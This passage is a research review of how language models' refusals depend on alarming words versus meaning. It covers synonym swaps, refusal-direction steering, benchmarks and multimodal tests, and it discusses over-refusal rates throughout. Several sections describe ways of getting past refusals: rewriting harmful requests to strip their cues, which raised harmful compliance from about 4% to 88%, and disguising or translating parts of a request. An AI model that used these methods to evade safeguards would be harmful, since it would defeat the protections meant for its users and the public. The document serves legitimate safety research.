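To study words that have a role in the request, unlike inserted words, Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that a model had refused. They deleted each word in turn to find the one whose deletion moved the model's internal state furthest away from refusal. They then replaced that word with a synonym, drafted by a language model, that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 28 points in Qwen3.5-4B but only 3 in Llama-3.2-3B, with the other six models in between. Replacing an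 inert word instead changed refusal by at most 2 points in any model, which is within the range of chance, so editing a prompt doesn't lower refusal by itself.

The effect on Llama was small partly because its refusal rate was already low. In a similar experiment, it refused only 13% of the harmless prompts, and replacing the highest-scoring word with a synonym lowered this by 5 points. Qwen3.5-4B started at 93% and fell by 28 points, so it still refused about 65% of the prompts after the replacement. Other words, the topic or the meaning of the prompt must account for those refusals.

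On harmful prompts from OR-Bench, replacing one word with a synonym lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. This figure covers only the 64% of prompts for which the drafting model produced a usable replacement. Another 11% failed automatic checks, and in about a quarter the word, such as "bomb", had no synonym that wasn't also associated with harm. A one-word edit can't separate wording from meaning in these last prompts, where the two are probably most closely linked.

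Replacing one word reduced refusals much more than it increased harmful answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate fell by 23 points, while the share of responses that a guard model classified as harmful rose by 4. In Qwen3.5-27B, refusals fell by 8 points and harmful responses rose by 0.4. The gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a response only if the model explicitly declined, so a model that quietly steered towards a safer answer would no longer count as refusing. They also counted responses that declined and then answered anyway.

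### Did the synonyms keep the meaning?

Many of the edited prompts did not ask for the same thing as the originals, according to the study's own checks. Two language models that had no part in the drafting, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged each pair. The first two rows of the table cover harmless prompts. In one row, the researchers chose the word to change by deleting each word in turn, and in the other by looking up each word's score in a ranking of the model's vocabulary. The table gives the fall in refusal as a range across the eight models.

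| Edit | Same request, GPT-6 Luna (%) | Same request, Claude Haiku 5.5 (%) | Fall in refusal, all edits (points) | Fall where both judges accepted the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, harmless prompts, word found by deletion | 61 | 79 | 3 to 28 | 2 to 16 |
| Synonym, harmless prompts, word found by ranking | 33 | 53 | 5 to 29 | 5 to 20 |
| Synonym, harmful prompts | 58 | 71 | 8 to 23 | 1 to 10 |

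For inert words, the judges accepted 81% to 97% of the replacements. Alarming words are evidently harder to replace without changing the request.

The last column is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone. The effect there is clearly smaller than the headline result, but 19 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment still showed a fall larger than chance would explain. The comparison is imperfect because requiring both judges' approval also changes which prompts remain, and prompts with a close synonym may differ from those without one. The judges agreed on 80% of the pairs, and most disagreements were over edits that Claude Haiku accepted and GPT-6 Luna rejected. No human annotators checked the edits.

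Most of the drop in refusals came from replacing the original word, and choosing the synonym carefully added little. On harmless prompts, a random synonym from the drafted candidates lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the candidate with the lowest score in the model's vocabulary ranking lowered it by another 2 to 8. We would expect this if the original word were an unusually strong trigger, but also if it carried a harmful implication that any milder word would lack.

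### Separating the word from the prompt

Why do such different words have similar effects? To investigate, Zhang and colleagues used the 24 word pairs and 96 prompts mentioned earlier, which gave 2,304 combinations, and read the model's state just before its reply. For prompt p and word pair w (such as "bomb" and "garden"), the shift is

D(p,w) = state with the harm word − state with the neutral word

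They then split each shift into four parts:

D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

- μ is the average shift over all prompts and word pairs.
- A(p) is the amount by which the average shift in prompt p differs from μ.
- B(w) is the amount by which the average shift for word pair w differs from μ.
- I(p,w) is the remainder, the part specific to that word pair in that prompt.

Each part is a long list of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for a single number. Suppose two word pairs cause shifts of 7 and 4 in one prompt, and 3 and 2 in another. Then μ is 4, the average of all four. The first prompt's average is 5.5, so its A is 1.5. The first pair's average is 5, so its B is 1. For the first pair in the first prompt, μ, A and B add up to 6.5. The actual shift is 7, so I is the remaining 0.5.

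In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the shifts, the prompt part for 32%, the word part for 15% and the remainder for 23%. A simple keyword detector would react almost the same way in every prompt, so μ and the word part would account for nearly all of the total. Here they account for 45%. The prompt clearly affects how the model processes an added word, although prompts differ in length and topic as well as in what they ask for.

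The large shared part means that different harm words shift the model's state in a similar direction. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with μ, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the pairs for "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

A direction fitted to some prompts and words might not apply to others. To check this, Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts into four groups and the word pairs into four groups. When they tested one group of prompts with one group of word pairs, they recalculated μ from the other 72 prompts and 18 word pairs, so the direction didn't depend on the prompts or words being tested. The harm word still moved the state the expected way along this direction in 95% of cases.

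The size of this movement also predicted how much refusal changed, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after the researchers removed the average effect of each prompt and each word. They fitted a separate direction for each of the eight models, and the correlations on new prompts and words ranged from 0.32 to 0.77. In every model, the fitted direction did better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions.

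### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the direction affects refusal or only correlates with it, Zhang and colleagues also changed the models' states directly. In prompts with an added harm word, subtracting 1.5 times μ lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. Adding the same amount in the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of equal size moved refusal by at most 2 points.

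A further test on Qwen3.5-4B isolated the shared part more exactly. The researchers subtracted a multiple a of μ from the state with the harm word and added the same multiple to the state with the neutral word. If R is everything in the shift except μ, the gap between the two states becomes

(μ + R) − 2aμ = (1 − 2a)μ + R

Setting a = 0.5 removes the shared part and leaves R unchanged. This lowered refusal by 8.0 points for the prompts with harm words and raised it by 8.6 points for those with neutral words. The shared direction therefore causes some of the words' effect, but not all of it.

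This direction accounts for even less of refusal in general. Subtracting three times μ lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 21.5 points from 88.6% on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, but by only 4.1 points from 98.6% on the toxic prompts. Perhaps the toxic prompts put the model so far past its refusal threshold that a moderate push makes little difference. Either way, the model can recognize most of them as requests to refuse without relying much on this direction.

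### Ranking the whole vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues next appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and ranked the words by how far they moved the model's state along the direction. Two rankings based on separate halves of the prompts correlated at 0.95.

Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes ranked highest. "Bomb", the standard example of a trigger word, was at the 97th percentile, below about 2,000 other words. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused, "bomb" dropped to the 70th percentile, and "shoot" dropped from the 91st to the 25th. The two rankings correlated at 0.32. A word's effect therefore depends on the prompt around it, and "shoot" may matter mostly when the rest of the prompt already suggests danger.

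To test whether a ranking of internal shifts predicts refusals, the team appended 40 words from across the ranking to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the top 1% raised refusal by 37 points and words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 17. The ranking based on over-refused prompts correlated with the words' effects at 0.92, compared with 0.55 for the one based on ordinary prompts. For the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlations ranged from 0.54 (Llama-3.2-3B) to 0.96 (Qwen3.5-0.8B).

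The rankings also differ between models. Correlations between the rankings of the seven other models ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, and the Qwen models' rankings were the most alike. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models, far more than chance would produce. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, found a similar mixture of agreement and difference across 25 models. Words related to theft and insults scored highly in several model families, while others, such as "sneak", stood out mainly in Qwen and Gemma. Their evidence is less direct, because they trained a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals and then examined which words influenced the classifier.

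People are not good at guessing which words will make a model less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words of six types by hand, including words that suggested permission, education or professional work. None of the types significantly lowered refusal, and one, words about containment, raised it by 7.5 points.

Adding a whole sentence of reassurance can also increase refusals. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) put a statement such as "I'm a defense lawyer" before 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts. Refusals rose significantly in three of four small open models, and the fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused either way. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization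 and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the mention accounted for most of the gap. They suspect that models associate such claims with attempts at deception. If so, the models are using the words as evidence of the user's purpose, which is crude interpretation but more than a reaction to alarming vocabulary.

Context also matters for the alarming words. In XSTest, "kill" is often the highest-ranked word in both a harmless question and its harmful counterpart, but the direction still separated the harmless questions from the harmful ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.998. So although Zhang and colleagues built the direction from isolated words, a prompt's position along it depends heavily on what the words mean together.

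### Attention to the word or later processing?

An earlier explanation of over-refusal was that models pay too much attention to harmful words. Attention has a technical sense here. It is the mechanism by which a model, when computing its state at one token, draws on information from earlier tokens, with a weight for each. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe and measured how much a word such as "kill" influenced the verdict:

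influence = |sum over attention heads of (attention weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)|

An attention head is one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer, and the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the loss on the model's prediction. The harmful word had a similar influence whether the question was safe or unsafe. It generally had more influence than a blank marker in the same place, and a system prompt about safety increased its influence in every layer. Shi and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on harmful words as a shortcut and neglecting the full meaning of the sentence.

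The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. The formula takes an absolute value, so it shows how much a word matters but not whether it pushes the verdict towards "safe" or "unsafe". As with the attribution methods applied to XSB, a model that understands the whole question can still depend on "kill". The experiment also tested classification rather than actual refusals.

Shi and colleagues' behavioural evidence is stronger. They replaced words in trivia questions with variables named after alarming words, such as "unethical", and defined each variable in the prompt. The questions kept their meaning, but the refusal rate rose from zero to 100% in all three Llama 2 models they tested, and to 10% in GPT-4. They didn't try variables with neutral names, so the odd format may have caused some of the refusals.

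Zhang and colleagues found no extra attention to harm words in Qwen3.5-4B. The attention weight, summed over heads, was 7.17 on the harm word and 7.36 on its neutral partner, a difference that chance could explain. They also traced which parts of the network produced the shift along the direction. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token's state at a time, contributed 73%, while attention heads reading the harm word directly contributed 1%. Nearly all of the shift arose from layer 18 onwards of the 32-layer model.

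Attention can still matter despite these results, because an MLP at the end of the prompt can react to an earlier word only if another component has carried information about that word there. Equal attention weights on "bomb" and "garden" can still deliver different information, and a classifier could tell the two kinds of word apart with at least 92% accuracy from what the attention heads read. Only eight of Qwen3.5-4B's layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 use a different mechanism to carry information between tokens, which directly contributed 24% of the shift.

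The two accounts may describe different stages of one process. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Harmfulness was easier to detect in the output of attention, especially in early layers, while late MLPs contributed most to refusal. Altering attention in earlier layers shifted the model's tendency to refuse, but restoring the later MLPs' original output removed much of that shift. This suggests that attention detects harmfulness and the MLPs turn that signal into a refusal. These roles are not settled, however, because *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) found that attention made the largest individual contributions to refusal in four open models.

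### Larger models and other languages

Zhang and colleagues tested no closed models, and the largest commercial systems may be less sensitive to single words, though size alone doesn't ensure this. Pu and colleagues found that over-refusal fell with size among Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters but rose in the Gemma and Qwen families.

Campbell and colleagues provide some evidence on larger models. They studied 2,390 competition requests that legitimate defenders sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. However, the researchers did not create the two groups by editing the same prompts. Requests with these terms may also have concerned more sensitive tasks, so the 19-point gap probably overestimates the effect of the words.

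Campbell and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply matching keywords. A classifier given only the presence of security terms and claims of authorization predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.572, barely better than chance. With embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the whole prompt, it reached 0.827. But the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained the security terms. Such a rare feature can't predict most refusals, even if it has a strong effect when present. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary and topic, so the higher AUC doesn't show that the models responded to the purpose of each request.

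Zhang and colleagues tested only English text, and the work on legal prompts gives reason to expect different results in other languages. Kucherenko and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments in three languages, with and without a statement that the user worked for a supreme court. The statement raised the refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French, and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German.

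## Do models refuse harmful requests that contain no alarming words?

Models often refuse harmful requests that contain no alarming words, but it depends on how much of the alarming language an experimenter removes. In one 2026 study, two small models refused harmful prompts about as often whether or not the prompts contained words from a list of triggers. But in another study that year, ten models gave harmful answers to few of the original requests and to most of them after a rewrite removed the overt cues. Neither study changed only the wording. Tests that split a danger between a harmless image and a harmless text come closer to isolating composed meaning, and recent open models fail roughly half or more of one such test.

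### Harmful prompts without listed trigger words

In July 2026, Alex Kwon published *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a two-by-two test of small open models that compared harmful and harmless prompts, with and without trigger words. Kwon listed trigger words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud, and counted any inflected form as a match. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and the harmless prompts without trigger words came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Only 54 harmless prompts contained a listed word, too few for the fourth group, so Kwon filled it with harmless questions from XSTest whether or not they contained one. Each group had 120 prompts. Kwon pre-registered the design, fixing the word list and the labels before seeing any results.

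| Type of prompt | Refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Refused by SmolLM2-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | 100 | 66 |
| Harmful, without a listed word | 100 | 59 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59 | 12 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8 | – |

The earlier formulas give Qwen's refusals a meaning effect of 66.5 percentage points, a wording effect of 25.5 and an interaction of −51. The wording effect comes entirely from the harmless prompts.

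Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of refusal from the two properties:

log-odds of refusal = constant + β₁ × (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 if alarming, otherwise 0)

For SmolLM2, harmfulness multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 (coefficient 2.83), and alarming wording multiplied them by about 1.7 (coefficient 0.55). For Qwen, the coefficients were 5.12 and 2.20, but the first is hard to interpret because Qwen refused all 240 harmful prompts. With such data, an ordinary logistic regression can always improve its fit by increasing the harm coefficient, β₁, so the value of 5.12 must depend partly on how the fitting procedure limits large coefficients.

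The wording coefficients may reflect more than wording, because the two groups of harmless prompts come from different datasets. Qwen may have reacted to something else about XSTest's questions, such as their style. Kwon therefore treats the coefficients as upper bounds, and bases the main conclusion that refusal depends primarily on harm on the two harmful groups, which share a source.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Qwen's refusal rate was at the ceiling in both groups, so its results can't show whether the listed words matter. SmolLM2's rate was below the ceiling, and it fell by 7 percentage points when the listed words were absent. Kwon describes this as a small but real effect of wording, but with 120 prompts in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The data therefore fit anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to one of nearly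 20 points. The two groups also contain different requests, which may differ in topic or severity.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that its list of trigger words omits some alarming language. Kwon's examples of prompts without trigger words include one about destroying a boss's car and one about committing insider trading. Most readers would find "destroy" and "insider trading" alarming in this setting. The experiment shows that Qwen can refuse a prompt that contains no word from the list, but not that it would refuse one without any alarming language.

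### Benchmarks full of overt cues

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined how much alarming language standard test prompts contain by counting the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests. Many were what they call "triggering cues". Some have negative associations in themselves, such as "steal confidential information" and "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught", consist of neutral words that signal bad intent when combined or when they appear in a harmful request.

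Golchin and Wetter argue that people with bad intentions rarely incriminate themselves so openly, so a high refusal rate on these prompts overstates a model's safety. Their claim about real misuse is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the benchmark prompts with requests from people who tried to misuse a model, not just counting words in benchmarks.

The benchmarks are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter converted each prompt into an embedding and compared every pair within a dataset. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts closely matched another, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts still had a match at 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts matching another at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample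 of the same size.

Some of this similarity may come from stock openings that the prompts share, though Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the problem. Repetition makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Golchin and Wetter had only 207 distinct AdvBench requests left after merging prompts with a similarity above 0.9. Kwon used 240 AdvBench prompts in the two-by-two test, so at least 33 must closely repeat another, and the results are less certain than the number of prompts implies.

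### Rewriting the requests

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the prompts to remove the overt cues while trying to keep the harmful purpose and relevant details. They gave both versions to ten models. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for six of them and the average for all ten.

| Model | AdvBench, original (%) | AdvBench, rewritten (%) | HarmBench, original (%) | HarmBench, rewritten (%) |
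|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 92.3 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Average of ten models | 3.9 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 79.1 |

On StrongREJECT, a third benchmark that Golchin and Wetter had not used when designing the rewrites, the average rose just as much, from 3.5% to 88.1%. The effect therefore extends beyond the first two datasets, and it appears in models from many developers.

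An answer to a rewritten prompt counted as harmful only if the judge rated it both unsafe and usable in practice. The judge compared each answer with the original harmful purpose and was supposed to give a safer rating if the rewrite had lost that purpose. This precaution is sensible, but the judge was also GPT-5.1, so if GPT-5.1 didn't notice the first time that a rewrite had drifted from the original, it might miss it again.

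Golchin and Wetter also minimized the models' reasoning where they could, running Gemini 3 Pro at its low setting and the Claude and Grok models without extended reasoning. A model that reasons at length before answering might recognize the purpose of more of the rewritten requests. Several of these models are also well behind their developers' current ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how the newest models would respond.

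Golchin and Wetter conclude that the refusals come more from the cues than from any real recognition of harmful intent. They suspect that developers' internal safety tests and training data have the same weakness, because a method based only on public benchmarks worked on models from every developer. This evidence is indirect, since a method can also work because the rewritten requests are harder to interpret.

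### Why the two results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies count different words as alarming. Golchin and Wetter treat "commit insider trading" as a triggering phrase, while Kwon puts a prompt about committing insider trading in the group without trigger words. Kwon compared prompts that differed in only some of their alarming words, whereas Golchin and Wetter tried to remove all such words. A model that refused any prompt containing an openly criminal or violent phrase would produce both results.

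The results probably differ more because of how the prompts changed than because of model size, since the size gap is fairly small. Kwon's main model, from the Qwen family, has 1.5 billion parameters, and Golchin and Wetter's tests included the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model gave harmful answers to 92% of the rewritten AdvBench requests.

A model that interpreted whole requests might also produce both results, because the rewrites changed each request's context as well as its vocabulary. If the new context makes the purpose look innocent, a model may answer because it interpreted the new request reasonably, even though someone could use the answer for the original purpose. As with the two requests about igniting a pyrotechnic material, the conclusion depends on how broadly one defines meaning.

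The total rise in harmful compliance has three parts:

total rise = V + C + I

Here V is the rise from changing only the vocabulary, C is the rise from changing only the context, and I is the extra rise or fall from changing both together. Golchin and Wetter measured the total, which was 84 points on AdvBench, but their design can't separate the three parts. Their results would fit a vocabulary effect of either 10 or 80 points.

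Results from smaller edits give some reason to doubt the higher figure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one word in harmful prompts with a milder synonym, harmful answers rose far less than refusals fell. But replacing one word is a much weaker change than removing every cue, so the true effect of vocabulary could still be large.

A decisive experiment would use four versions of each harmful request: the original, one with new vocabulary, one with a new context, and one with both. All four would ask for the same information at the same level of detail, in text of similar length and formality. People who didn't know the hypothesis would check that each version kept the original purpose. A separate group would rate how alarming the words were, so that the result didn't depend on one researcher's list of alarming words. The experimenter would also edit harmless requests on the same topics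 in the same way, to check whether the model understood the new wording and how cautious it was in general.

This design would still need the usual precautions against ceiling effects and muddled replies. It would also leave out some requests, because certain harmful aims, like the word "bomb", have no unalarming equivalent. For those, an experimenter can move part of the meaning out of the text.

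### A harmless image and a harmless text

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a request's meaning can depend on a picture. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which neither the image nor the text is significantly harmful alone, but the combination is dangerous. One case pairs a view of the ground from a rooftop with a message asking for encouragement to explore new worlds. The message sounds like a wish for a fresh start, but with the photograph it suggests that the user may be thinking of jumping. The message contains no alarming words, so a model can only respond safely by combining it with the photograph.

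SIUO has 167 hand-written cases covering nine areas, including self-harm, crime, privacy and religion. The texts could not contain violence, hate speech or open encouragement of dangerous acts, and the images could not show explicitly harmful content. Two commercial safety filters each rated about 95% of the inputs as safe. Another 102 cases, made with help from GPT-4o, came from a starting set of 2,000 images, which suggests such combinations are hard to find. The hand-written cases were harder for some models. Gemini 1.5, for example, responded safely to 52% of them and to 75% of the cases made with GPT-4o.

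The main measure is the safe rate, the share of responses that a judge considers safe. This is broader than a refusal rate because a model can also respond safely by warning the user or suggesting something else. A separate measure records whether the response was useful. In the original human evaluation, GPT-4V had the highest safe rate, at 53%, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%.

Automatic judges make noticeable errors on this benchmark. GPT-4V's safety judgements matched human judgements about 82% of the time, and *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found about 85% agreement using GPT-4o. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, especially if the scores come from different judges.

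Newer open models still do poorly. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports results that correspond to safe rates of 53% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 46% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 31% for Gemma-3-12B and 40% for Gemma-3-27B. The larger model did better in the Gemma family but not in the Qwen family. In an initial experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% of the time when the danger depended on the image.

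This 45-point gap suggests that explicit wording matters a great deal, but the gap is smaller on another benchmark, HoliSafe. There, the same model gave harmful answers to 33% of openly harmful texts paired with safe images and to 57% of pairs in which the text and image were each safe on their own, a gap of 23 or 24 points. The categories also contain different requests, so neither comparison isolates the effect of wording.

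Xiao and colleagues made a closer comparison by pairing the same unsafe image and the same underlying aim with two texts, one openly harmful and one innocently phrased. In the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions were close together along an axis for general content but far apart along an axis for refusal. This is evidence that wording has an effect separate from that of topic. The models may still have interpreted the two versions differently, because stating a harmful aim openly also removes any doubt about it.

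A model can fail these tests because it misses the danger or because it recognizes the relevant object but doesn't act on it. Xiao and colleagues read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, half of them from SIUO. In 37%, the response showed no sign that the model had taken the risky part of the image into account. In the other 63%, the model engaged with the relevant content but didn't treat it as a safety problem, so better image recognition would not fix these failures. For instance, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its components.

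### Changing the image and keeping the words

A benchmark that contains only dangerous combinations can't distinguish a model that understands them from one that refuses everything. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) therefore builds a four-cell test from SIUO's 167 hand-written cases by replacing the image, the question or both with harmless ones.

| | Question from SIUO | Ordinary question |
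|---|---|---|
| **Image from SIUO** | Dangerous combination | Harmless |
| **Substitute image** | Harmless | Harmless |

They used two substitutes for each single swap and one version with both parts replaced, which gave six versions of each case and 1,002 in total. If r is the refusal rate in a cell, the effect of the combination is

r(SIUO image, SIUO question) − r(SIUO image, ordinary question) − r(substitute image, SIUO question) + r(substitute image, ordinary question)

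A model that refused only the dangerous combination would score 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100. One that reacted only to the wording of the question would refuse it with either image and score 100 − 0 − 100 + 0 = 0. A model that reacted only to the image would also score 0. The score has the same form as the interaction between wording and harmfulness in the earlier two-by-two test, but a large positive value there meant that refusal required alarming words, while here it means that the model has combined two harmless parts.

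MSSBench, a related benchmark, has a set of chat questions in which the words stay the same and only the pictured scene changes. In one case, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows a person's position on the track. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled 88.4% of these cases as safe or unsafe, with 94.3% accuracy on the safe scenes and 82.5% on the unsafe ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% overall.

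Models could still have used a shortcut, because the unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule that labelled an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Barrios and Barrios created a smaller set of 88 pairs on which this rule does no better than chance. Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on that set, and Muse Spark again scored 81.8%, so these two models were evidently not relying on image size. This is good evidence that leading commercial models can recognize a danger that the words don't reveal.

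However, a model that recognizes a danger when asked about safety may still fail to respond to it in conversation. Asked to judge safety, the small open models Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B both gave the train track a higher probability of being unsafe than the rail yard. Given only the user's question, both answered with camera settings and neither mentioned the track. Three other models, which weren't told which scenes were dangerous, judged the two models' answers across the chat questions and found that they barely differed between safe and unsafe scenes. The models' safety labels therefore overstate how safely these small models behave in ordinary use, and the same could be true of larger ones.

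*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark of captioned images in which the caption and the picture are each harmless alone. For example, the caption "look like a million bucks" over a picture of a machine making banknotes suggests counterfeiting. Another version keeps the picture but changes the caption so that the combination is harmless. The benchmark contains 659 harmful items and 971 harmless ones.

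GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 score of 81 at telling the two kinds apart, while six open models scored between 46 and 67. Macro-F1 averages performance on each class, and guessing scores about 50. When Saha and colleagues told the models to describe the image and the text separately before considering them together, the open models' scores rose by an average of 17.5 points. In their explanations, the open models usually described both parts correctly but were much worse at explaining how the two combined to cause harm.

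On the stricter test of matched pairs, no model labelled both versions correctly in more than 35% of pairs, even though some had respectable overall scores. This test measures classification, so it can't show how often the same models would refuse. The harmless captions were also deliberately positive, and that tone could have made them easier to identify, which if anything makes the low scores more striking.

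### Fine-tuning on paired examples

A fairly small amount of training can improve responses to these combinations. Lee and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B to write two questions about each suitable image in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. One was an ordinary question with a helpful answer. The other sounded innocent but was dangerous when paired with the image, and its target response was a refusal followed by a safer suggestion.

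Qwen3-VL-32B also checked that the second question was harmless without the image, that the image clearly showed the relevant hazard, and that answering the question in that setting could cause harm. Only 710 of more than 122,000 photographs passed every stage. The training set has 1,400 examples from 700 images according to the main text, but 1,420 from 710 according to the appendix. None of the images came from SIUO.

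| Model and training | Safe rate on SIUO (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 26.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, paired fine-tuning | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pragma-VL | 59.9 to 61.1 | 41.0 to 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, paired fine-tuning | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Pragma-VL | 64.3 to 68.9 | 23.4 to 25.0 |

Over-refusal here is the share of harmless questions from another benchmark, VLGuard, that the model refused. Lee and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, so the true rates are probably lower than those in the table.

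Pragma-VL, a more elaborate method that uses reinforcement learning and a much larger dataset, produced similar safe rates but far more over-refusal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Pragma-VL, because Lee and colleagues had less computing power than its developers and had to reconstruct part of its data preparation. They also designed their own training set specifically for dangerous combinations, whereas Pragma-VL has broader aims.

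The increase in general caution measured on VLGuard is too small to explain the gains on SIUO. Those gains may still overstate how much the models learned about composed meaning. Qwen3-VL-32B both wrote the training responses and judged the SIUO results, so it may have favoured answers similar to its own. The suggestions after each refusal were also modelled on the style of SIUO's reference answers, which the judge saw. The judge also accepted any response that didn't contradict SIUO's safety warning, so a model could sometimes pass without detecting the hazard.

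About three-quarters of the training images involved dangerous behaviour, such as risky actions near water, traffic or heights, and none involved misinformation. SIUO covers a broader range of dangers. Lee and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show how durable the new behaviour is, because very different training methods can produce similar scores.

The pairing also leaves one shortcut open. Every image appears with a question to answer and a question to refuse, so a model can't fit the training data by refusing certain images. But the dangerous questions never appear with a safe image, so a model could learn to recognize the type of question that calls for refusal, perhaps from the generating model's phrasing, and ignore the picture. VLGuard's harmless questions are a weak test for this because nobody wrote them to become dangerous beside a particular image. The four-cell version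 of SIUO is a better test, and Lee and colleagues describe their fine-tuned model as refusing the dangerous combination and complying with the other three. Adding each dangerous question to the training set with a safe image and a helpful answer would close the shortcut more directly.

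## What happens when only part of a request is translated or disguised?

Translating or disguising part of a harmful request usually makes refusal less likely. The drop in refusal rate ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, and some of the largest drops come from models that no longer understood the request. Only a few experiments vary which part is translated, and their support for the idea that the alarming words matter most is mixed.

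### What each hypothesis predicts

If refusal depends on a trigger word, hiding that word should sharply lower the refusal rate, and hiding any other word should have little effect. If refusal depends on composed meaning, the rate should stay the same whichever words the experimenter hides, as long as the model can still work out the whole request. If the model uses individual words as evidence about meaning, hiding the trigger word should lower the rate, but less sharply.

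If a model refuses harmful requests just as often after a key word is translated into a widely used language, that is only weak evidence that it responds to meaning. A model trained to refuse such requests in both English and Spanish could have learned a trigger word in each language, so it might still react to the translated word.

Refusal can also fall because the model no longer understands the request, so its overall rate has two parts:

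refusal rate = u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₀

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it understands and 10% of those it doesn't. If a disguise cuts the share it understands from 100% to 60%, its overall refusal rate falls from 95% to 61%, even though it still refuses 95% of the requests it understands. Under the composed-meaning hypothesis, a disguise doesn't change the refusal rate on understood requests. Under the trigger-word hypothesis, that rate falls when the disguise hides the trigger, but most studies report only the overall rate.

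### Requests that mix languages throughout

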